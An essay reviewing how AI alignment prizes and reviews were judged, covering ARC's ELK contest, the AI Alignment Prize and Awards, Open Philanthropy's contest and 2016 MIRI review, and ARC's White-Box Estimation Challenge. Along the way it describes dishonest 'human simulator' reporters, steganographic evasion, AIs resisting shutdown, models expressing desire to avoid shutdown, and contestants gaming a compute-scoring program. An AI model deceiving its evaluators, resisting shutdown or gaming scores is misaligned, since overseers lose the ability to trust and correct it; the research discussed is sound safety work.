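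A commenter objected that known methods of scrambling take an absurd amount of computation, and quoted an estimate of 10²⁷ years to scramble a small circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. ARC answered that this didn't matter in the worst case. Suppose human simulation takes *S* units of computation, translation takes *T*, and scrambling multiplies the computation by a fixed number *k*. However large *k* is, *kS* is less than *T* in some cases, because ARC allows *T* to be arbitrarily larger than *S*. The commenter accepted this as a counterexample but still expected the detector to work in practice. That seems reasonable, and an experimenter might well want to try a method that ARC had ruled out.

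Training could penalise reporters that change their answers a lot when the world has changed only a little. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the diamond. If this takes a second, the camera records it. If he keeps trying, halving the time on each attempt, he eventually gets the screen up between two frames and the camera misses it. The direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone every time. The human simulator gives the same answer until the last attempt, when its output changes to the diamond still being there, although the last two attempts were almost the same.

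The difficulty is in measuring "a little". The obvious method is to compare the numbers inside the predictor, but the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, and adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly while reversing its meaning. The direct translator would then be the one whose answers change sharply, so it would receive the penalty.

Some entrants wanted to restrict which parts of the predictor the reporter could see, because the human simulator needs information about what the camera shows, while the direct translator needs the facts behind it. If the reporter chooses the parts, it may sometimes need fewer of them to work out what a person will believe than to work out the truth. If the builder chooses them in advance, an honest reporter may be unable to answer, because the predictor might not store a given kind of fact in a fixed place. If the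 builder chooses them at random, any selection that contains enough information for honest translation may also contain enough for simulation.

ARC found it unclear whether a proposal to let the reporter choose deserved a prize, because the counterexample to it had the same structure as one in the ELK report but wasn't technically the same. Most proposals in this family also had other ingredients that needed a more complicated counterexample, so ARC usually didn't have to decide.

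One proposal is for another AI to compress the predictor's state into a summary before the reporter sees it, keeping what is needed to answer questions and discarding what would let the reporter reconstruct the video. But the most compact summary might come from simulating a person. It would record which of the worlds that person considers possible best fits their expected answers, and it would repeat their mistakes. ARC wasn't sure that this was computationally feasible and admitted that the proposal seemed to make a dishonest reporter's job harder.

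One approach tests the reporter by changing the predictor's state to match a hypothetical that a person picks, such as the door having been open. The builder makes the smallest change that gets the reporter to say the hypothetical is true, then reruns the rest of the predictor's calculation. The person checks whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. An honest reporter should do well, because the change would spread through the predictor's own model of the world.

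The breaker's reporter checks one fixed spot in the predictor. If that spot is normal, the reporter simulates a person who has seen the video. If the spot has changed, the reporter treats the change as a coded description of the "what if" and makes up answers that fit it. Writing a short code into one spot is a smaller change than altering the predictor's representation of the door, so the builder's procedure will select it and the reporter will pass every test.

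A builder could start with a predictor so simple that honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. The builder could then make the predictor slightly more powerful at each step, hoping that updating an honest reporter is always easier than replacing it with a dishonest one. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason. They expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, since this takes only small updates.

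The counterexample is a predictor that begins to model the world in a second way. ARC illustrates this with the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. A predictor can follow every square, or it can follow the moving shapes, called gliders, that the squares form. A predictor that follows squares might start to follow gliders too, giving them very little weight at first. An honest reporter would need a complete translator for gliders straight away. Adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler, but the reporter would then be honest about some things and not about others.

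One proposal is to have the predictor pass part of its work to an AI assistant that reasons in human terms. The predictor would seem to need to describe the situation honestly to get useful help. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor instead describes an imaginary room with a computer in the corner. The computer is running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and its output is very important to what happens next in the room. The assistant works out the output, which gives the predictor its answer without it having described the real situation.

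Many other entrants suggested methods that work from outside the reporter. Some proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agree, but this helps only if some are already honest, and human simulators might agree with each other even more than honest ones do. Others proposed training the reporter in a simulation, where the right answers are available. ARC thought that people couldn't build enough sufficiently realistic simulations by hand. If an AI had learned to produce them, people would need to elicit what that AI knew.

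### What the judging was worth

ARC was happy with the number and quality of the submissions, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that it hadn't seen. But most explored approaches it had also considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. ARC may have already found most of the promising ideas, or the entrants may have converged because they had all read the same report, tried to get past the same nine features and followed the same advice about where to look. A contest designed this way can't show which explanation is right, because that would require giving the problem to people who hadn't read ARC's attempts.

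ARC set the problem, supplied the counterexamples and decided which entries survived them. When Karnofsky wrote *Consider trying the ELK contest*, the organisation consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, two of the ELK report's three authors. They knew the problem as well as anyone, and they were paying people to overcome their own objections, so they had some reason to judge entries generously. But no outsider checked whether their counterexamples worked.

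ARC said that in judging the submissions it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and no doubt plenty of mistakes, which it didn't have time to correct. It also warned that failing to win a prize wasn't a consistent signal about a proposal's value, since many submissions with interesting ideas hadn't met the condition for one.

Winning a prize wasn't clear evidence that a proposal would work in practice either. One entrant won $10,000 for proposing a version of the reporter that is useful to another AI. When they later published the proposal, they said they knew of no very convincing counterexample but weren't sure the method was promising in practice. ARC had awarded the prize for a proposal that was hard to break under the contest's assumptions, and such a proposal may be quite different from one that a laboratory should use.

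A long exchange under the results shows how easily a judge could mix up proposals. One entrant had won a prize for one idea and a mention for another. The second idea reversed the usual method by training a model to guess the predictor's internal state *z* from a question *Q* and an answer *A*. To answer a question, one would look at the actual state and choose the answer that makes *P(A|Q) × P(z|Q,A)* largest. The first factor is how likely the answer was before looking at the state, and the second is how well the answer explains that state.

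The entrant expected this to favour honesty. They argued that going from the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond is simple, while listing everything a person might mistake for a diamond takes extra work. ARC had grouped the idea with reporters that are useful to another AI, an approach that fails because of steganography. The entrant replied that steganography would only make this model perform worse, because training rewarded it for accurate probabilities and any hidden code would make them wrong.

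After several exchanges, the judge realised that they had been looking at the entrant's second submission, when the entrant meant the fifth. The judge then agreed that the fifth seemed more promising than the versions that steganography defeats. The judge suggested a different way it might fail, but said this was not yet a formal description. The mix-up happened after the contest, so it doesn't prove that ARC had misjudged the original entry. But it came to light only because the entrant, who knew the proposal well, kept arguing in public.

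Most of the other verdicts were never checked this way. Entrants gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) permission to publish their proposals, and a reader of its first-round results asked where to find them. ARC decided to publish summaries of the main families and encouraged people to post their own entries. The summaries explain the reasoning well enough for a reader to dispute a counterexample, as the commenter did with obfuscation. But without the full set of submissions, nobody outside ARC can tell whether it put each one in the right family or rejected a good one.

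In the comments, one critic also questioned ARC's requirement that a method work for every possible model. Data alone can't determine which reporter training will produce, so a solution has to use something about how the model is built. The critic thought ARC's requirement ruled out the most promising solutions of this kind. Xu was more hopeful and put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at "maybe 1/3rd". After about nine months of work, ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had found no fundamental reason why the problem should be impossible.

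### ELK after the contest

By November 2022, Christiano was describing a different approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, which would learn why the diamond normally appears on camera and then flag any case in which it appears for some other reason. The Alignment Research Center had already released a paper on how to reason formally from the assumption that two things are independent unless someone gives a reason why they aren't. According to the center's blog, this mathematical problem was then central to its approach to ELK.

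According to the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), some of the many approaches in the ELK report were related to ARC's new work, but most were "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". Jacob Hilton, who wrote *A bird's eye view*, had won $10,000 in the first round of the contest and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. ARC had hoped to find researchers through the contest, and at least one winner, Hilton, went on to work on its agenda, though he might have done so anyway.

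The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved further from the original problem. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) says that ELK made sense philosophically but describes trouble seeing what experiments one could run on current models. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a researcher credits the fastest progress since 2022 mostly to the more concrete goal of beating random sampling.

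The post gives a simple example in which an AI's output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Someone who understands the system well enough to know that the conditions are independent can multiply the three chances and get one in 10¹⁸. Estimating the separate chances takes only about three million samples, while waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. Real networks are far more complicated, and ARC expects that a computer rather than a person would have to use the explanation of how one works.

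ARC still faces some of the contest's difficulties in this work. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher speaking for himself returns to scrambled programs, a worry that was enough to break a family of proposals in 2022. He writes that if someone could scramble a trained network in that way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms.

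He is less hopeful about mechanistic anomaly detection, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and he can't explain how it would work. It is "mostly on the back burner", but ARC's website still refers readers to the ELK report for an account of its broader agenda and methods.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also changed how it runs contests. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in which entrants receive a network with random weights and write an algorithm that estimates its average output. ARC runs the challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts competitions, and most of the judging is automatic. The score is the average squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a minimum multiplier of 0.1. Entrants can improve their scores by making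 their algorithms more accurate, without persuading anyone at ARC that their ideas are good.

The first prize round offered $50,000. The next has a pool of at least $100,000, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives a deadline of 17 October 2026. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still wants to reward ideas as well as scores. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC will award $10,000 in one round and $20,000 in the other, at its own discretion, to the method that most improves its understanding.

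Automatic scoring also has problems. ARC warned entrants that they could cheat the program that counts how much computing they use, and told them not to. One participant found that two of the contest's documents described the score differently, and asked ARC, which confirmed which one was correct. These problems are easier to fix than a disagreement about whether a counterexample is plausible.

Another participant asked what knowledge supported ARC's bet that methods for random networks will lead to methods for trained ones. ARC replied that it had examples in which the underlying principle appeared to hold, knew of no compelling counterexamples, and had some more abstract philosophical reasoning. It said the choice of research direction was a judgement call.

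## Other open contests and how their judges decided

ARC gave its entrants a list of counterexamples to beat. Most other alignment contests have given their judges more discretion, and one has largely replaced its judges with a test. Judges with discretion reward work whose value they can recognise, which depends on what they already know and care about. If a fixed test decides the prize, it rewards whatever the test measures, even if the organisers hoped to reward something else.

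### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who both wrote for LessWrong, offered $5,000 for work that advanced the understanding of AI alignment, and Paul Christiano supplied the money (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017). The organizers didn't set a particular problem. Entries had to be first posted publicly online during the contest, so the judges could normally see who had written them.

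Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano received far more entries than they had dared to hope for, and tripled the prize money. Three more rounds followed, with the results that LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists:

| Round | Entries | Winning entries | Prize money | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| Second | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| Third | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
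| Fourth | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The prizes add up to $60,000, although the same page gives a total of $50,000.

In the fourth round, Alexander Turner won $7,500 for a way to limit an AI's side effects by penalising it for changing its ability to pursue other goals. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant won the same amount for *Embedded Agency*, a series about the puzzles facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai won $2,500 each. Probably no scoring rule could rank a training penalty against a set of conceptual puzzles, so the organisers had to rely on their own judgement of value. Their *Announcement* names the winners without giving reasons.

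It also ended the prize, because fewer people were taking part each time. In the comments, one of the organisers said that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was a stronger incentive, but a contest with fewer entries has less prestige and so attracts even fewer the next time. A commenter argued that the number of entries should instead settle somewhere above zero, because each entrant has a better chance of winning when there are fewer rivals. The results favour the organiser, at least over four rounds, since the number of entries fell every time even though the money per entry rose more than fivefold.

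The organiser also thought that novelty had attracted many of the early entrants. One participant suggested that about 30 people had tried alignment research and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. The participant had felt this way in the second round, and others agreed. One of them had come to see the prize as a reward for established people who would have done the work anyway, and had stopped thinking about it.

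Another commenter looked for winners who had a full-time project outside alignment and found none. One winner replied that he had been doing coursework and research on molecule design at the time, and had developed his idea in five to ten hours a week. So a spare-time entrant could win, but it took months of thought, and entrants who lost weren't paid for that time.

The prize produced some work that might not otherwise have existed. One entrant usually avoided publishing anything without substantial theorems. Without the prize, they would probably not have written an essay on their research agenda, or would have written it much later.

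One commenter defended paying top researchers for work they were already doing, arguing that this wastes money at first but that other people may put in months of effort once they believe the prizes will continue. The commenter thought this could take more than a year and recommended promising future rounds in advance. The organisers had said only that they would award further prizes if the first was successful, and they stopped after about a year, so they never tested the idea.

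By the end of the discussion, the organiser had decided that a prize for the best work wasn't the best use of the money. He thought beginners need gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes contest. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons he had learned, but a commenter who later looked for the post couldn't find it.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards aimed at beginners deliberately. Its organisers launched two contests in 2022, and *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* said that people who had never done alignment research were the main target audience. Each contest concerned a specific problem:

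- Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI remains competent in unfamiliar situations but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. For example, if a game-playing AI always finds a coin at the end of the level during training, it may learn to run to the end and ignore the coin when someone moves it.
- The shutdown problem is to design an AI that pursues its goals competently but doesn't try to prevent people from switching it off, or to make them do so. This is difficult because an AI usually can't achieve its goal while it is off, which gives it a reason to resist.

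Entrants submitted 500-word summaries. Junior researchers screened them and passed the better ones to senior judges, and the organisers planned to ask many of the promising entrants for a longer version. The senior judges who commented on the winning entries were John Wentworth, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI.

A reader found rules on the contest's website under which judges would grade entries blind at both stages. Half the marks would be for explaining how a proposal addressed a core problem or advanced the field, a quarter for understanding the problem, and a quarter for describing the proposal's limitations. But the organisers replied that they had posted an old version by mistake, so it is unclear whether the judges saw entrants' names.

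The panel attracted criticism before anyone had won. One machine learning researcher estimated that the four judges then listed had one first-author paper between them at the field's top conferences. He expected his colleagues to conclude that alignment researchers had plenty of money but couldn't find a senior scientist to take them seriously. Sam Bowman, another researcher, thought the judgements would probably be fair but worried that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small community would look suspicious to outsiders.

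The organisers answered that they had chosen judges from the few people who had thought hard about these problems. One of the four, Lauro Langosco, was first author on the first paper about goal misgeneralisation, and Soares was first author on a foundational paper about the shutdown problem. The organisers would have preferred precise criteria and a more diverse panel, but didn't think anyone had defined the problems well enough for such criteria.

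A commenter called Koen, who had written several papers on the shutdown problem, wondered how Soares and Wentworth would treat less radical proposals, because he associated them with the view that alignment requires an entire scientific revolution. He considered the technical side of the problem mostly solved, and said that Soares's paper had shown only that one approach failed. Another reader thought that Koen's own solution worked for a toy problem but not for real systems. An entrant who shared Koen's view would have had to persuade Soares, whose paper the entrant was disputing.

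According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest*, the organisers received 118 entries and awarded seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000, and several honourable mentions of $1,000. About 6% of entries won a final prize, while 16% of proposals in the ELK contest won at least $5,000. Nobody won the $100,000 advertised for an exceptional entry.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for his work on the shutdown problem. He proved that, under certain conditions, more useful agents will try to prevent or cause their own shutdown in more situations. He then chose to drop one of those conditions, completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them, and if it is indifferent, a small improvement to either option makes it prefer that one. Thornley's agent would have no preference between being switched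 off earlier and later, and a small improvement to either outcome wouldn't create one. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up to change when it is switched off.

Developers would train such an agent by putting it in the same environment many times and rewarding it for choosing evenly between the outcomes. Thornley called this speculative and warned that the agent might stop choosing evenly as it became more capable.

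Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two attractive conditions contradict each other. The first is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one that scores better on average. The second is that if one action scores better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer it, whatever the chances. This second condition prevents the agent from paying to change the chance of shutdown. An invented example with four actions shows how they conflict:

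| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first condition makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D, and the second makes it prefer B to C and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent has no best choice. Soares expected the result to be useful for examining other proposals, since anyone can ask which of the two conditions a proposal gives up. Readers can check the proof without trusting a judge, but deciding whether losing either condition matters takes judgement.

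Elliot Nelson suggested making shutdown attractive to the agent. An agent that is uncertain about its true objective might accept being switched off because it expects people to correct its beliefs and then put it back to work. Ethan Perez and three colleagues used language models to write tests of other language models. They found that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Perez had advised the contest, so the organisers divided the $6,000 among his colleagues, though this didn't change the judges' familiarity with him.

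The three winners on goal misgeneralisation were further from a usable method. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a mathematical framework that describes how a system comes to pursue something that is only correlated with the intended goal. He compared this to evolution, which made people love their children rather than want to spread their genes. Wentworth wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising", as Ruthenis recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa won $6,000 for a way to explain an agent's behaviour through a series of progressively simpler circuits, and Ngo found the idea rough but worth investigating.

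Paul de Font-Reaulx won $5,000 for arguing that an AI could learn to predict human preferences because people value most things for the sake of something else. Wentworth restated this in what he called "standard technical language" by comparing it to Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how variables in a probability distribution depend on each other. He said that the idea was new to him, but that he wanted it developed in more technical detail. A commenter believed the computer scientist Yoav Shoham had already tried to build something similar.

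These comments show that Wentworth gave credit for understanding a problem he knew well, even when the proposed solution was weak. Thornley's theorems generalised ones from Soares's own paper, and the organisers had asked for solutions that addressed the challenges in that paper. A contest looking for talented newcomers has good reason to reward understanding, and none of this means the judges were unfair. But an entrant who started from different assumptions would have found it harder to impress them, and a judge who hadn't read Shoham could easily mistake an existing idea for a new one.

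### Paying for disagreement

In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran the AI Worldviews Contest, which asked for considerations that might change the organisation's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The contest tried to make use of judges' ability to recognise a good argument without agreeing with it. According to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judging emphasised how well an entry uncovered or clarified considerations that changed a judge's beliefs.

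Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 entries and awarded six prizes totaling $225,000. Most of the winners gave reasons to worry less. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a $50,000 prize for arguing that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI in the next 30 years. David Wheaton won $37,500 for an essay that put the chance of AI systems becoming deceptively aligned by default below 1%.

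The judges sometimes chose an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners. Asked on the EA Forum how much the entries had affected the funder, he replied that he wouldn't interpret them as having collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". His announcement doesn't give any judge's estimates before and after reading the entries, so outsiders can't tell which entries met the criterion or by how much.

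Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge to its views came from outside the contest. It gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the results of a 2022 tournament on risks to human survival. It hadn't funded the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute.

### A score in place of a judge

OscarD's *AI safety prizes* (2026) describes prizes as useful when people know the target but not how to reach it or who is best placed to do so. A grant-maker has to decide who looks capable before the work begins. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute considered "team capability" when it chose 60 alignment projects from more than 800 applications. A prize with a fixed test doesn't require judging the team, but someone has to define the target first.

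The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge, an automatically scored contest on random networks. For the final ranking, AIcrowd planned to rerun each team's chosen program on networks that nobody had seen. The first full round used networks with 32 layers, up from eight in the warm-up. ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to analyse the network without sampling.

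A contestant who posts as jamesrahenry surveyed the published methods, with help from a language model, in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026). The best methods still ran the network on many inputs, some random and others in a designed pattern. Several teams used analysis to decide where to sample or to reduce the noise in their samples. One contestant measured a standard method of pure analysis and found that its squared error was about 40 times that of plain sampling. Another tested a more elaborate reference method from ARC. On networks with four layers, it was 46 times better than sampling, but with 32 layers the advantage fell to 1.3 times and became unstable.

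Contestants also studied the scoring system closely and found ways to improve their scores that may teach ARC very little about how to understand a network. Switching to less precise numbers halved the amount of computing counted against an entry, and one team gained about 3% by rewriting its program to do the same calculation with less computing. Another found that multiplying a standard estimate by 0.9921 cut its squared error to about a third, although nobody could derive the number from theory.

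The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) discretionary prize for ideas was a partial remedy. ARC told entrants it was less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants, careful performance optimisation and opaque code from language models. But the plan for the second round set aside $80,000 for the best scores, four times as much as for the best idea. A team could therefore win most of the money with methods that ARC would mark down when judging ideas.

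The two prizes also gave contestants different incentives to publish. ARC said that a technical write-up would greatly improve an entrant's chance at the discretionary prize, but a team competing on score had nothing to gain from helping its rivals. In a census that appeared in August 2026, one contestant examined 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost none of which had a public explanation. The leading teams had published nothing by then. Their errors were so small that it was becoming hard to tell whether an improved score reflected a better estimate of the true average or a closer match to random errors in the organisers' reference values.

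## The 2016 review of MIRI's papers by anonymous experts

The contests relied mostly on judges from inside the alignment field. In 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI, it asked for opinions from academic computer scientists as well as advisers who already knew the field, and didn't reveal who had written which review. It wanted this help because it found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate. MIRI wasn't part of mainstream academia, its research didn't always fit an academic subfield, and few people clearly had the background to judge it.

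This was single-blind review, which means that the reviewers knew who had written the papers but the authors didn't know who was reviewing them.

### What MIRI was working on

The papers came from MIRI's "Agent Foundations" agenda, a search for a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Soares (2016) explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that MIRI's researchers chose problems by imagining designing an aligned AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for obstacles they couldn't overcome even then. One was self-reference, because the best existing theories of reasoning fail when a reasoner has to think about itself. Another was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that follows from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. MIRI hoped that a good theory would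 help developers understand how their systems reasoned, and doubted that they could make smarter-than-human AI safe otherwise. It didn't expect anyone to build advanced AI out of formal logic.

One of the papers, *Inductive Coherence*, is about logical uncertainty. For example, nobody knows whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7, but mathematics already settles the answer, so standard probability theory allows only a probability of zero or one. A sensible person would say about one in ten, and would want the probabilities of the ten possible digits to add up to one.

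The paper describes an algorithm that takes a mathematical statement *f* and a number *n*, and returns a probability *M(n, f)*. As *n* grows, the algorithm does more work and the probability converges, approaching one if *f* has a proof and zero if its negation has one. MIRI's researchers also wanted the probabilities to converge as the algorithm moves along a list of statements in which each one implies the next. Although the statement changes at each step, the probabilities should converge because a later statement can't be less likely than an earlier one. The researchers proved that an algorithm can do this.

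One reviewer noted that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, so it grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. That would be about four billion steps when *n* is 5 and more than 10³⁰⁰ when *n* is 10.

A companion paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, is about learning from patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of pi should be as confident that a distant digit is a 5 as that it is a 3, even without a proof. But the results of long calculations arrive late. If the *n*th result takes about *eⁿ* steps to arrive, a learner has seen only about log *T* results by step *T*. The paper gives an algorithm that eventually predicts as well as the best possible forecaster, as long as the algorithm can consult that forecaster.

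### Five results, three sets of published reviews

MIRI supplied five papers or results that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy influenced the choice by asking for work by newer staff, to find out whether another hire was likely to contribute much. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, because he was a reviewer.

MIRI said it had also submitted *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, the only paper on its list that it had written with academic publication in mind. Open Philanthropy left the paper out because it didn't meet the other criteria. One of these may have been to avoid Christiano's collaborations, since he had co-written earlier work on the same problem. MIRI had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result, but Open Philanthropy had them reviewed as two papers.

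The reviewers were four advisers to Open Philanthropy and eight outsiders, of whom seven were computer science professors and one was a graduate student. Open Philanthropy named the advisers as Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, but not the outsiders. It published reviews of only the three finished papers:

| Work | State in 2016 | External reviews | Internal reviews | Published reviews |
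|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Finished | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Optimal Predictors* | Unpublished draft | 2 | 2 | None |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Finished | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | Finished | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction | Not yet written up | None | 2 | None |

There are seven external reviews, although Open Philanthropy says it commissioned eight people. Some internal reviews are missing because only three of the four advisers agreed to publication. MIRI had asked to keep the logical induction result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, saw a presentation of it and wrote reviews.

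The outside reviewers assessed whether each paper was new, sound and clear, how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results, and whether the results helped explain good reasoning when there isn't time to deduce everything, while the advisers considered whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it was compared with other safety research. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers met for a day to discuss what they had learned.

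### The verdicts

The best-received paper was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. HOL is a formal logic that computers use to check proofs, and the paper shows how to use HOL to reason about its own proofs. This might one day let a program check that a new version of itself is safe to install. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and estimated that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. But the reviewer pointed out that nobody had tried the method on a self-updating program.

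One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive work from MIRI they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". They expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it was useful, so problems with proofs about proofs probably wouldn't come up. The other adviser also doubted that the problem would matter in practice, but rated the paper about as promising as other safety research they had seen.

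Neither external reviewer was very impressed by *Inductive Coherence*. One listed five objections. For example, someone who needs to decide soon would have to use the algorithm's early answer, and there is probably no general way to tell how close that is to the final answer. This reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The other reviewer said the result's importance was largely subjective and that others might feel differently.

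An adviser objected that an AI could meet MIRI's standard and still be dangerous, because the standard allows the AI to be certain of something false as long as it would correct itself with more time. The adviser also argued that an AI that misses patterns can still be safe if it is appropriately uncertain.

*Asymptotic Convergence* did worst, although its two external reviewers disagreed about how easy its results were to derive. One thought an expert could reproduce them in a couple of weeks and might need a month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive them in a day or two. The first reviewer listed nine earlier works on learning from delayed results and said the paper had missed or misdescribed some of the research. The second thought the problem was too new for the paper to build on earlier work.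 These disagreements are a reason not to put much weight on any single reviewer's verdict, particularly when a paper had only one external reviewer.

The first reviewer also found several gaps in the main proof but suspected that the authors could fix them. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and one of the authors published clarifications. This correction is perhaps the clearest benefit of the review, since it is valid whatever anyone thinks of MIRI's agenda.

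Open Philanthropy concluded that most of the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. It compared all the work it had reviewed, taken together, to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

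### A grant despite the reviews

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Because of the reviews, it gave $500,000 instead. It made this smaller grant despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research.

One reason was that Open Philanthropy didn't fully trust its own verdict. Christiano had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, perhaps because he understood it better. But he had also worked with MIRI, which might have made him more optimistic too. Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in a field that had few of either. It gave MIRI credit for describing the alignment problem early and for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. It thought one could argue for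 giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Keeping the reviewers anonymous did not remove the ties between MIRI and the people making the decision. *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, a guide for donors, called the funder's disclosures "painful to read" and said that one would normally hope analysts and their subjects didn't share a house. It also criticized the review for not comparing a donation to MIRI with a donation to anyone else.

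### What MIRI had predicted

Before the papers went out, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, asked Soares to predict the reviews. He thought that having the predictions first might help Open Philanthropy decide what to make of the results. Soares gave each paper a probability of receiving "good", "meh" or "bad" reviews. His forecasts for the external reviewers can be set beside a rough summary of what they wrote:

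| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Favourable |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Lukewarm |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Mostly unfavourable |

Soares expected the advisers to rate MIRI's progress more highly on its own terms than on whether it mattered for AI risk. For *Inductive Coherence*, he gave a 45% chance of "good" on the first question but only 20% on the second. He also expected most of them to feel that they didn't really understand why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty. This was a good prediction. The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* wasn't sure what obstacles MIRI had in mind and had to speculate.

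His least accurate prediction was about the HOL paper, which received a favourable review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one found gaps in a central proof.

MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, lukewarm reviews are very little evidence about its progress. But someone who thought MIRI's work was poor would also have predicted lukewarm reviews, so they don't favour MIRI's explanation over the explanation that the work was poor. The HOL review counts against MIRI's explanation, because an outsider with the right background recognised good work without a long conversation. It counts only slightly, since the paper was closer to an established academic field than the others.

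In comments that Soares published with his reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky had given another reason to expect unimpressed reviewers. He argued that techniques people could use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think they could have come up with the idea themselves. He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused. He could well be right about some useful ideas, but if useful ideas look obvious, it is hard for an outsider to tell a simple insight from a trivial result.

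### Soares's reply

Soares answered the published reviews point by point and agreed with much of the criticism. He thought the harshest review of *Asymptotic Convergence* was "quite good" and accepted nearly all of it. He wrote that neither that paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was particularly compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the incompatibility between the simplest way to respect logical relationships and the simplest way to learn from patterns. Trying to combine the two had led to logical induction.

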